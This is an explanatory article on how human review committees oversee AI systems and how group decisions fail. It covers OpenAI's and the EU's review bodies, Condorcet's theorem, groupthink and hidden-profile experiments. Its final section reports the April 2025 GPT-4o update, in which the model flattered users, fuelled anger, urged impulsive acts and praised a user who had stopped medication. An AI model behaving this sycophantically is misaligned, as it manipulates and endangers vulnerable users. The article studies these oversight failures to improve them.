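# How human review committees judge AI systems, and where group decisions go wrong

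## Who reviews AI systems, and how separate opinions become one verdict

Companies and governments usually ask a group, rather than one person, to judge whether an advanced AI system is safe enough to train, release or keep in use. Such a group is a review committee, whether it only advises or also decides, and its verdict is the single conclusion it reports, such as "risk is low" or "do not release". The members rarely agree at first, so every committee needs a way to combine their opinions. Depending on the method, the verdict can be more accurate than the members' own judgments, or it can leave out what the best-informed member knew.

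Review committees are one form of what researchers call human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human work to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and note that people often share this work across levels of an organisation and between organisations. Some oversight happens in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Review committees mostly work more slowly, judging the system as a whole.

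### The committees, and which of them decide

Most review committees only advise. Of the six main kinds, only a board committee can ordinarily delay a release on its own authority, and even its decision depends heavily on what managers tell it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A spokesperson said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* that the group's leaders serve one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh views. An internal group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence, and the status of those staff at OpenAI is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times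 report that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

A board committee sits above the internal group. In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board, as it announced in *Update on safety and security practices*. The founding members were a machine learning professor (Zico Kolter, the chair), a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate general counsel. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, can delay a launch until it is satisfied.

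An advisory ethics board has no such power. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, on policy and does not clear individual models for release. Its latest advice on AI is the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026. Some companies, including the police equipment maker Axon, have set up ethics boards for their own products.

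A red team tries to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its faults, then gives its findings to someone else as evidence for a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, lists red-teaming by human experts among the evidence the company uses to check the results of its standard tests. When a red team finds a fault, that proves the fault exists, but finding nothing is much less conclusive because the team may have looked in the wrong places.

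METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is an outside evaluator. It helped investigate a recent incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in their October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR in that work. Outside evaluators also give advice, usually by invitation. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, so the company decides when to ask and whom. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the EU's AI Office described a workshop on how independent such evaluators should be and what qualifications they need.

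The public expert panel is the newest of these bodies. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for a scientific panel. On 1 June, the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms. Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and on 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its legal powers against the developer, but it is not required to, under the Commission's *Article 90*.

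### The steps of a review, and the error that can enter at each

All committees follow roughly the same six steps in a review. Someone frames the question, someone selects the evidence, the members judge it, they discuss it, they apply a decision rule, and a person with authority acts.

The error at this step is shared framing, in which the way a question is put steers all the reviewers in the same direction before they can disagree. Suppose the evidence about a model is thin. If a committee has to say whether there is proof of a dangerous ability, it will answer no, and the model goes ahead. If the same people have to say whether they can rule the ability out, they will also answer no, and the model waits. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes chosen the cautious form, treating a model as over a threshold because staff could not rule out that it was.

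A frame also determines what counts as a danger. The company's definition of systemic risk centres on severe harm, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Before release, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It is still developing a method for harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Reviewers could therefore answer every question they are given correctly and still miss a harm from manipulation.

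The error at the next step is omission, because members see only a selection of the evidence, and the people who select it often have a stake in the result. OpenAI's board committee hears about evaluations from company leaders. The EU panel can ask for a developer's documents, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets strict conditions. A third of the members must authorise the request, the AI Office must find it necessary and proportionate, and only the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) and the contributors, normally two, then get access. On a panel of 60, the other 57 may have to vote on an alert without having read the documents behind it. Their verdict will depend on how much those three can pass on, a difficulty psychologists study as "hidden profiles".

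Each member then forms a judgment, and may misread the evidence or lack the training to read it. When a machine has prepared the material, members may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, was concerned that people will watch AI less closely as its accuracy improves. This was an expert's expectation, not a measurement, but someone who has checked two hundred correct summaries does have little reason to expect a fault in the next one.

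Discussion can correct these mistakes or spread them. The best-known way it spreads them is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when a cohesive group's desire to agree overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. This can happen even if members are unconvinced, as long as they keep quiet. At the same National Academies workshop, Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams handle mistakes, said that oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent, and fear of being thought negative stop people from voicing safety concerns. Melissa Valentine described data scientists who worked closely with users, had little standing in their team, and had to compromise on analytic practices they considered important.

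A committee can only weigh the doubts that staff are willing to bring to it, and fear for their jobs can also keep staff from speaking up. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, the three wrote to the company's oversight bodies, arguing that the way it dismissed them has made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. OpenAI's position, as the Associated Press reported in October 2026, is that the three broke policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

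After discussion, a committee turns individual judgments into a verdict using a decision rule, which may be an average, a majority, consensus, or a veto for each member. The EU panel needs a simple majority of its members to issue an alert, which for 60 members means 31, so a member who never replies has in effect voted no. But the panel's procedures must also provide for voting by silence, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects in time, so not replying is in effect a yes vote. OpenAI's rule for capability thresholds is looser, a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, though IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that its newer guidelines for training runs would give each of several senior reviewers a veto. Committees can go wrong by using a rule that does not fit the stakes, as when a majority outvotes the one member with a well-founded warning or one mistaken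 member vetoes useful work.

Finally, someone with authority decides whether to act on the verdict. OpenAI's leaders can reject what the Safety Advisory Group recommends. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to take measures, and it closes the alert if it takes none. A correct verdict can therefore have no effect. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", which arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

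Adding committees does not necessarily make review more rigorous. *A Paralysis Prescription*, a commentary from Stanford Law School, criticises a consultancy's advice to set up at least seven oversight bodies for AI. It argues that each body's members will assume the others have done the rigorous checking, so all of them will approve without scrutiny. The commentary presents no data, and it concedes that deliberate friction may suit fields such as healthcare. One remedy is to write down who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how the EU's code does this. The code requires developers of general-purpose AI to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it (managing it day to day), supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that the whole arrangement works.

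### Why a group can beat the people in it

The classic argument for using a group instead of a single reviewer is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each reviewer has the same probability p of being right. It also assumes that reviewers err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If p is above one half, the majority of an odd-sized group of three or more is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

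If five reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least three of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose the three. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36.0%, and all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, 14 points more than one reviewer alone. With eleven such reviewers, it would be right 92% of the time.

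By the same arithmetic, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate when p falls below one half. If a misleading frame lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 40%, the majority of five is right only about 32% of the time, and the majority of eleven only 25%. The larger committee will probably still look more authoritative to an outsider.

A reviewer's overall accuracy can also hide the problem. Reviewers might recognise a safe system 90% of the time but a dangerous one only 40% of the time, perhaps because they are used to systems turning out fine. If one system in ten is dangerous, each reviewer is right in 85% of cases, and a majority vote of five is right in about 92%. The majority clears 99% of safe systems but catches only 32% of dangerous ones, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. For a safety review, missing more dangerous systems outweighs the gain in overall accuracy, but a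 simple score of correct verdicts would show only the gain.

None of these percentages comes from a real committee. Nobody can say that a given safety reviewer is right 70% of the time, because the truth about a model's dangers often comes out late or not at all. The theorem's conditions still apply, though. Members must do better than chance on the kind of case that matters, and they must not all be wrong on the same cases.

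### When reviewers err together

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Reviewers read the same briefing, trained in the same field, answer to the same employer and heard the question in the same words. Mistakes that people tend to make together for such reasons are correlated errors, and there is a simple formula for what they cost. If n reviewers each give an estimate, and r is the average correlation between their errors, the group is worth

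n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. With r = 0 the reviewers are fully independent and the formula gives back n. With r = 1 they all make the same error, and the group is worth one person however large it is.

The formula comes from the variance of the average estimate, which measures how far that average tends to stray from its expected value. If every reviewer's error has the same variance V, the average of n independent estimates has variance V/n. Correlation r between the reviewers' errors raises this to V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of opinions is the number of independent reviewers whose average would have that same variance.

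Sixteen reviewers with r = 0.3 are worth 16/5.5, or about 2.9, independent reviewers. Adding people at the same correlation barely helps. A panel of 60 is worth 3.2, and no panel can exceed 1/r, or about 3.3. Lowering the correlation helps much more, since sixteen reviewers with r = 0.1 would be worth 6.4. The 0.3 is only an illustration, as the correlation on any real AI review committee is unknown.

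Members of the EU panel may not work for an AI developer, and no country may have more than three of them. The ban on industry ties removes one incentive that members might otherwise share. The limit by country probably does less for independence, because a Finn and a Portuguese who have read the same papers on AI evaluation may well have the same blind spots. Expertise can also both help and hurt a reviewer's judgment. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on AI safety in government, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. The board's chair expects him to strengthen the Safety and Security Committee's work. He should be able to spot things that a retired general would miss, but he may also share more assumptions with the staff whose evidence he sees.

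The formula measures how much the errors scatter, but it does not capture a bias that pushes every estimate in the same direction. If all sixteen reviewers always put the risk ten points too low, their average will also be ten points too low, and adding more reviewers would only make them more confident in the wrong number.

### Better than whom?

People who claim that groups judge better or worse than individuals are often making different comparisons. Suppose five reviewers must estimate how many of 100 hidden test prompts will get a harmful answer from a model, and the true number is 30. Working alone, they write down 10, 20, 25, 45 and 60. After talking, they agree on 22.

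| Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Average member (mean of the five errors) | 16 |
| Best member (who wrote 25) | 5 |
| Plain average of the five answers (32) | 2 |
| Group after discussion (22) | 8 |

This group's error was half that of its average member. But a group can easily match or beat its average member, even without discussion, because the plain average of several estimates is never further from the truth than the members are on average. Guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low.

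The group did poorly compared with its best member. This is a demanding comparison and partly an unfair one, because the best member is usually known only afterwards and may just have been lucky. It is fair when a company could have known in advance whom to ask. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time, four others are each right 65% of the time, and all five judge independently. The majority is right about 84% of the time, so the company would do better to ask the expert alone.

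Comparing the group's answer with the plain average of its members' independent answers shows the effect of the discussion itself. Here the average of the five independent answers was within two of the truth, but after discussion the group's answer was eight away. An experimenter who had compared the group only with its average member would have concluded that the discussion helped.

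## Experiments on groupthink and on facts that only one member knows

Irving Janis argued that discussion can make a group's answer worse because the members want to agree, which he called groupthink. Researchers who study hidden profiles blame how the facts are distributed among the members before discussion, an explanation that applies even when nobody feels pressure to agree. Groupthink is far more famous, but the experimental evidence for hidden profiles is much stronger.

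### Janis's theory and the cases behind it

In 1972, Janis described groupthink as a chain of causes. Certain conditions make a group strive for agreement, which shows in symptoms. These symptoms accompany faults in how the group decides, and those faults produce bad decisions.

Irving Janis thought the most important condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members like each other and value belonging to the group. His original theory also listed insulation from outside opinion, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and the lack of a methodical procedure for deciding. He later added similar outlooks among the members, high stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem.

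Groupthink has eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their own doubts quiet, press dissenters to conform and mistake silence for unanimity, and some become "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. Groupthink is predicted to make a group consider too few options and objectives, overlook the risks of its preferred option, fail to reconsider options it rejected, search poorly for information, read what it finds selectively and make no contingency plans.

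Janis built his theory of groupthink from historical cases. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research, Janis began with four American fiascoes: the failure to defend Pearl Harbor, the crossing into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up. Ramon Aldag, a critic of the theory, wrote in The Psychologist that Janis apparently considered experiments and surveys sterile and artificial.

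Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which is a serious weakness. Cases picked for their bad outcomes cannot show how often close-knit groups with forceful leaders decide well. Readers who know that a decision ended in disaster will also look through the minutes for someone who kept quiet, and they will usually find one.

Later researchers studied historical cases with stricter methods. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored ten cases against a standard description of groupthink. They confirmed Janis's sorting of his seven cases, and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to the striving for agreement, while cohesion and stressful circumstances were not. A study of 19 international crises found that American interests fared worse when the decision process had more faults. This supports the last step in the theory, that a faulty process leads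 to worse outcomes, but the study didn't test what caused the faults.

The case closest to a release review is NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements in the presidential commission's report on the accident, and twice as many were evidence for groupthink as against it. But the commission was investigating a disaster, so its report has the same hindsight problem as Janis's histories.

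### Groupthink in the laboratory

Experiments avoid hindsight because the researcher sets the conditions before the result is known. Esser found eleven such studies. To make groups cohesive, experimenters put friends together, told members that their attitudes matched, or offered a prize to the best group. Cohesion made little difference, and some results contradicted the theory. In one experiment by Leana, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine experiments and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though large groups held together by personal liking may do worse.

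Tests of groupthink found more support for the role of leadership. Groups with directive leaders generally brought up fewer facts and considered fewer solutions. In Leana's experiment, groups whose leader stated a solution early tended to accept it, but their members privately agreed with the group's solution less than members of other groups did with theirs. If that carries over to review committees, a unanimous verdict under a forceful chair is weak evidence that the members are convinced. Some evidence also suggests that groups without a sound procedure make worse decisions.

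Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, judged much the same experiments less favorably. They counted fewer than two dozen empirical tests of any kind in 25 years. Few experiments had produced the low-quality decisions that are supposed to be the hallmark of groupthink, and none had supported the theory's full chain of causes. Some positive results were close to trivial, since groups told to limit their discussion did so.

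Both authors had worked on an experiment that did produce poor decisions. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues report it in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. They gave some groups a shared label to make them cohesive, and threatened some by saying that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat decided badly, as Janis would have expected. But according to Esser's summary, groups with neither cohesion nor threat also decided badly, which Janis's theory does not readily explain.

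Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this record. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, proposed replacing the theory with a general model of group problem-solving. Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory. More than a decade later, Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

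The best-supported claim about groupthink is that a leader who announces a preference early narrows the discussion. Janis's central claim, that closeness between members harms group decisions, has little support. So calling a failed AI review "groupthink" explains less than it seems to. It is more useful to know who spoke first and whether anyone had asked for objections.

### The best candidate whom most groups missed

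*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the standard experiment on hidden profiles. University students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate's full profile contained 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good, four bad and four neutral facts, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice for anyone who saw all the facts.

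In some groups, every member saw all the information. In the others, each member saw only part of it, though the four together had everything. One version steered everyone towards B by giving each member two of A's eight good points and all four of his bad ones, but all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. Another version steered two members towards B and two towards C, because the researchers expected disagreement to bring out more facts. The students knew that other members might have information they lacked.

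| How the facts were divided | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% (of 18) |
| Split, all members steered to B | 25% | 20% | 24% (of 21) |
| Split, two steered to B and two to C | 21% | 17% | 12% (of 17) |

In the lower two rows, support for A fell slightly after discussion, even though most of what members could tell each other was in his favour. Where everyone had been steered to B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Disagreement between B's and C's supporters didn't help A either.

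Groups mostly chose the candidate their members had favored on arrival. Across the whole experiment, a candidate whom three or four of the four members favored at the start won in 30 of 31 groups. Only seven groups with split facts chose A, and each included at least two members who had favored him from the start.

Stasser and Titus point out that A was the "best" candidate only in the sense that most of the available information favoured him. Nobody can say that he would have been the better president. The experiment measures whether groups use what their members know.

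### Why discussion repeats what everyone knows

Suppose five reviewers are deciding whether to release a model. They all know the same three facts in favour of release, and each also knows a different fact against it. Each reviewer therefore knows three facts for and one against, and leans towards release. Together they know three facts for and five against, so if all the facts weigh the same, they should hold the model back. But no reviewer can tell this until they share what they know.

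Stasser and Titus give two reasons why the discussion will probably not reveal it. One is simple arithmetic. If anyone who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, a fact known to n people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, each fact in favour comes up 83% of the time because five people might mention it, while each warning depends on one person and comes up 30% of the time. On average, the committee will hear 2.5 facts for release and 1.5 against. At least four warnings must come up to outnumber the three facts in favour, and the chance of that is about 3%, even if nobody is hiding anything or afraid of the chair. If reviewers mentioned 80% of what they knew, the chance would still be only 74%.

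The other reason is that people argue for what they already prefer. They remember the supporting facts more easily, and in a debate others expect them to defend their side. If reviewers who lean towards release mention warnings half as often, at p = 0.15, the expected number of warnings falls from 1.5 to 0.75. This explanation fits what the students remembered after discussion. Groups with split facts recalled more good points about the winner, and every member had read most of these points beforehand.

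Many later studies have replicated the finding. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information. They also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, and the difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research.

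Longer discussion does not necessarily improve a group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked mostly about facts that every member already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision. A review committee could therefore spend another hour on benchmark scores that everyone has read without improving its verdict.

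A committee may still decide badly after its members have shared what they know. People tend to judge new information by how well it fits their first preference, so they can hear a warning and discount it. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* combines nine studies of this tendency, mainly in people deciding alone. Because the tendency operates in individuals, a chair who makes sure everyone speaks will not necessarily remove it.

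### Seeing other people's estimates

Members can also influence each other without exchanging any facts, just by learning what the others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated things such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for coming close to the right answer. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

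Wild guesses made the ordinary average almost useless. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, and the average first guess was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large numbers by averaging on a logarithmic scale. The geometric mean of the guesses was 132.

Students who saw other people's answers moved towards each other, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Their answers also shifted so that the true answer lay nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. Their agreement would have misled an outsider who took it as a sign of accuracy.

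Members of a group can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. Suppose the five reviewers estimating the number of harmful answers, which was actually 30, had instead written 20, 25, 30, 60 and 90. The table shows several ways they might then influence each other.

| What happens next | New estimates | Group average | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 20, 25, 30, 60, 90 | 45 | 15 |
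| All move halfway to the average | 32.5, 35, 37.5, 52.5, 67.5 | 45 | 15 |
| Only the two furthest off move halfway to the average | 20, 25, 30, 52.5, 67.5 | 39 | 9 |
| All move halfway to the member who wrote 30 | 25, 27.5, 30, 45, 60 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| All move halfway to the member who wrote 90 | 55, 57.5, 60, 75, 90 | 67.5 | 37.5 |

In the second row, the spread has halved and the average hasn't moved, much as in Zurich. All five estimates are now above the true value, so a manager who read only the final range would rule out the correct answer.

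The diversity prediction theorem, which Lorenz and colleagues cite, explains this result. The squared error of the group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. At the start that is 925 − 700 = 225, and after everyone has moved halfway to the average it is 400 − 175 = 225. The members' estimates have become much more accurate on average, but the group's average is exactly as wrong as before. Losing diversity therefore doesn't by itself make the average worse, but it removes visible disagreement from which an outsider could have judged how uncertain the group was.

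### When influence helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts; a centralised network, where some people were much better connected than others; or a control group, where people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Influence made the average answer more accurate in the decentralised networks. In the centralised ones, accuracy depended on the people at the centre, as Becker (2018) explains in the dissertation that contains this study, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*.

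The improvement came about because people whose first estimates were far off tended to revise more than those who were nearly right. In the third row of the table, for example, the three best reviewers keep their estimates, the other two move towards them, and the error falls from 15 to 9. The last two rows show centralised groups, in which everyone follows one person. The group does well if that person wrote 30 and very badly if that person wrote 90.

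The shape of the network cannot explain the whole conflict with Lorenz. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key property, but the Zurich students also had equal voices, since they all saw the same average or the same set of estimates.

One difference is what the researchers counted as harm. Lorenz and colleagues were concerned with lost diversity and misplaced confidence, both of which can occur even as the group's average becomes more accurate. Another difference is the size of the experiment. Lorenz had only 24 group results for each arrangement, and the group's error fell slightly when students saw other people's answers. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to the inflated averages the students were shown, which happened to pull low guesses upwards. The 2011 result is therefore better read as a failure to find a clear benefit than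 as proof that there is none. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy (2014)* also describes the result as surprising, because people in earlier experiments had become more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from others.

The questions matter as well. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker. They write the group's estimate as

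ω × (one influential member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the plain average)

where ω runs from 0, when all have an equal voice, to 1, when one person dictates the answer. When a few first guesses were wildly high, groups did better with more centralised influence. When the guesses were spread more evenly, equal voices did better. The reason is that a few absurd guesses can ruin an average, while a member picked at random is unlikely to be the one who made them.

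The reviewers in the table illustrate this with ω = 0.5. Following a randomly chosen member beats the plain average in three cases out of five, but in the worst case the error rises from 15 to 37.5. A company forecasting sales might accept those odds, but a safety committee has more reason to worry about the rare large error. The committee could also question or discard the absurd estimate, which would correct the average without putting one person in charge.

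### Students who meet once, and committees that meet for years

None of these experiments show how often an expert committee misses a warning that only one member knows about, or whether it does so more or less often than students do. Stasser and Titus's participants were earning credit for a psychology course, and they had to rely on memory because they handed back their written descriptions before the discussion. Lorenz's students could earn at most 1.40 Swiss francs per estimate, and the experimenters deliberately excluded competition, group pressure and authority. A release committee can consult documents during its discussion, can adjourn to ask for another test, and may give one alarming result more weight than three reassuring ones.

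Groups may be better at sharing facts that only one member knows if some members already know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When some clues were known to only one member, groups that contained people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information. Experiments on strangers may therefore exaggerate the problem for a standing committee. The result is also hard to reconcile with Janis's fear of close-knit groups.

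Career incentives could have the opposite effect, because an employee who delays a launch may be passed over for promotion, whereas a student gains nothing by keeping quiet about candidate A's good points. The closest laboratory equivalent is telling people that they will have to answer for their decision, though answering to an experimenter for an afternoon only weakly resembles answering to an employer who wants to launch the product. When Kroon and colleagues told groups they would be held accountable, the groups found it harder to agree and took fewer risks, although a second study found similar effects on the discussion only among men.

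Members who meet repeatedly also develop reputations, which a single session cannot reproduce. Someone who has raised three false alarms may be taken less seriously the fourth time, even if they are right. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that groups with recurring tasks could base each member's influence on past results. That requires finding out who was right, but a committee that holds back a model will rarely learn what the model would have done.

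## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when testers' doubts lost to good metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and found out within three days that the update was a mistake. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to win their approval. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the launch, and the people who approved the launch knew that.

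The main account of the case is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one exchange reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

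### What the reviewers had in front of them

OpenAI tunes its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, engineers added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial individually, so the fault may have appeared only in the combined model.

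Reviewers of that model had four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for this update | Formal power to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | None described |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff in long use | Slightly off, according to some testers | None described |
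| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed | Yes |
| Small A/B tests (comparisons on a sample of live users) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it | None described |

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them focused on users who want to do harm. In a sycophantic conversation, the user is at risk even though nobody intends harm. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy, but no launch test checked for it.

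*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the decision was made. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

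The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts can be true if the team used the word among themselves but the review received a milder description. Unlike in a hidden profile, where the crucial fact never comes up, a warning was raised here, but it may not have included the most useful detail, that the problem was sycophancy.

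OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the other evidence, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It has since called this the wrong decision. It has not said how many testers had doubts or what rule it used to decide. Georgetown Law's open questions include who authorised the release and what score the update needed.

### Two good results with one blind spot

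Treating the complaint as one about tone made it reasonable to side with users, since a large sample of them can judge whether ChatGPT has a pleasant manner better than a few employees can. Users are much worse at judging whether the model is honest with them. Someone who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. This problem was known by 2025. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival developer, in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

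The ratings used in training and the A/B results both measured what users liked, so they were not two separate points in the update's favour. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so users in the A/B test were likely to approve of it whether or not the answers were good for them. The test mostly confirmed that the training had worked. If the errors of two such measures correlate at 0.9 (an invented figure), the formula for correlated errors makes them worth 2/1.9, or about 1.05, independent measures. Even that is too high, because both erred in the same direction.

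A bigger A/B test would not have solved this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and a trial with a million would include about 700. But if the model agreed with their delusions, some of them would presumably rate it highly and return the next day, so the test would count the harm as success. The actual test was also too short to show the effects of months of flattery, and OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

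The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval in the same way, but they did not measure sycophancy, so their good results had no bearing on the fault. Only the expert testers could have provided evidence of it. There were few of them, and their report was vague. Unlike users, they were comparing the model with a written standard.

### A wronged minority or an ordinary judgment call?

Many readers concluded that OpenAI had wrongly dismissed the testers who were right. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. In its own post-mortem, OpenAI comes close to agreeing.

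But everyone who wrote about the launch already knew how it had turned out, and Janis's case histories have the same weakness. Experienced testers who spend days with a new model will usually find something they dislike. If they had complained about most earlier updates, and those updates had gone well, launching this one was a reasonable decision with a bad result.

The answer depends on how often testers complain about updates that are fine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 200 updates have a serious behavioural fault and testers complain about 8 of those 10.

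| Complaints about the 190 sound updates | Total complaints | Share that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 57 (30% of them) | 65 | 12% |
| 19 (10% of them) | 27 | 30% |

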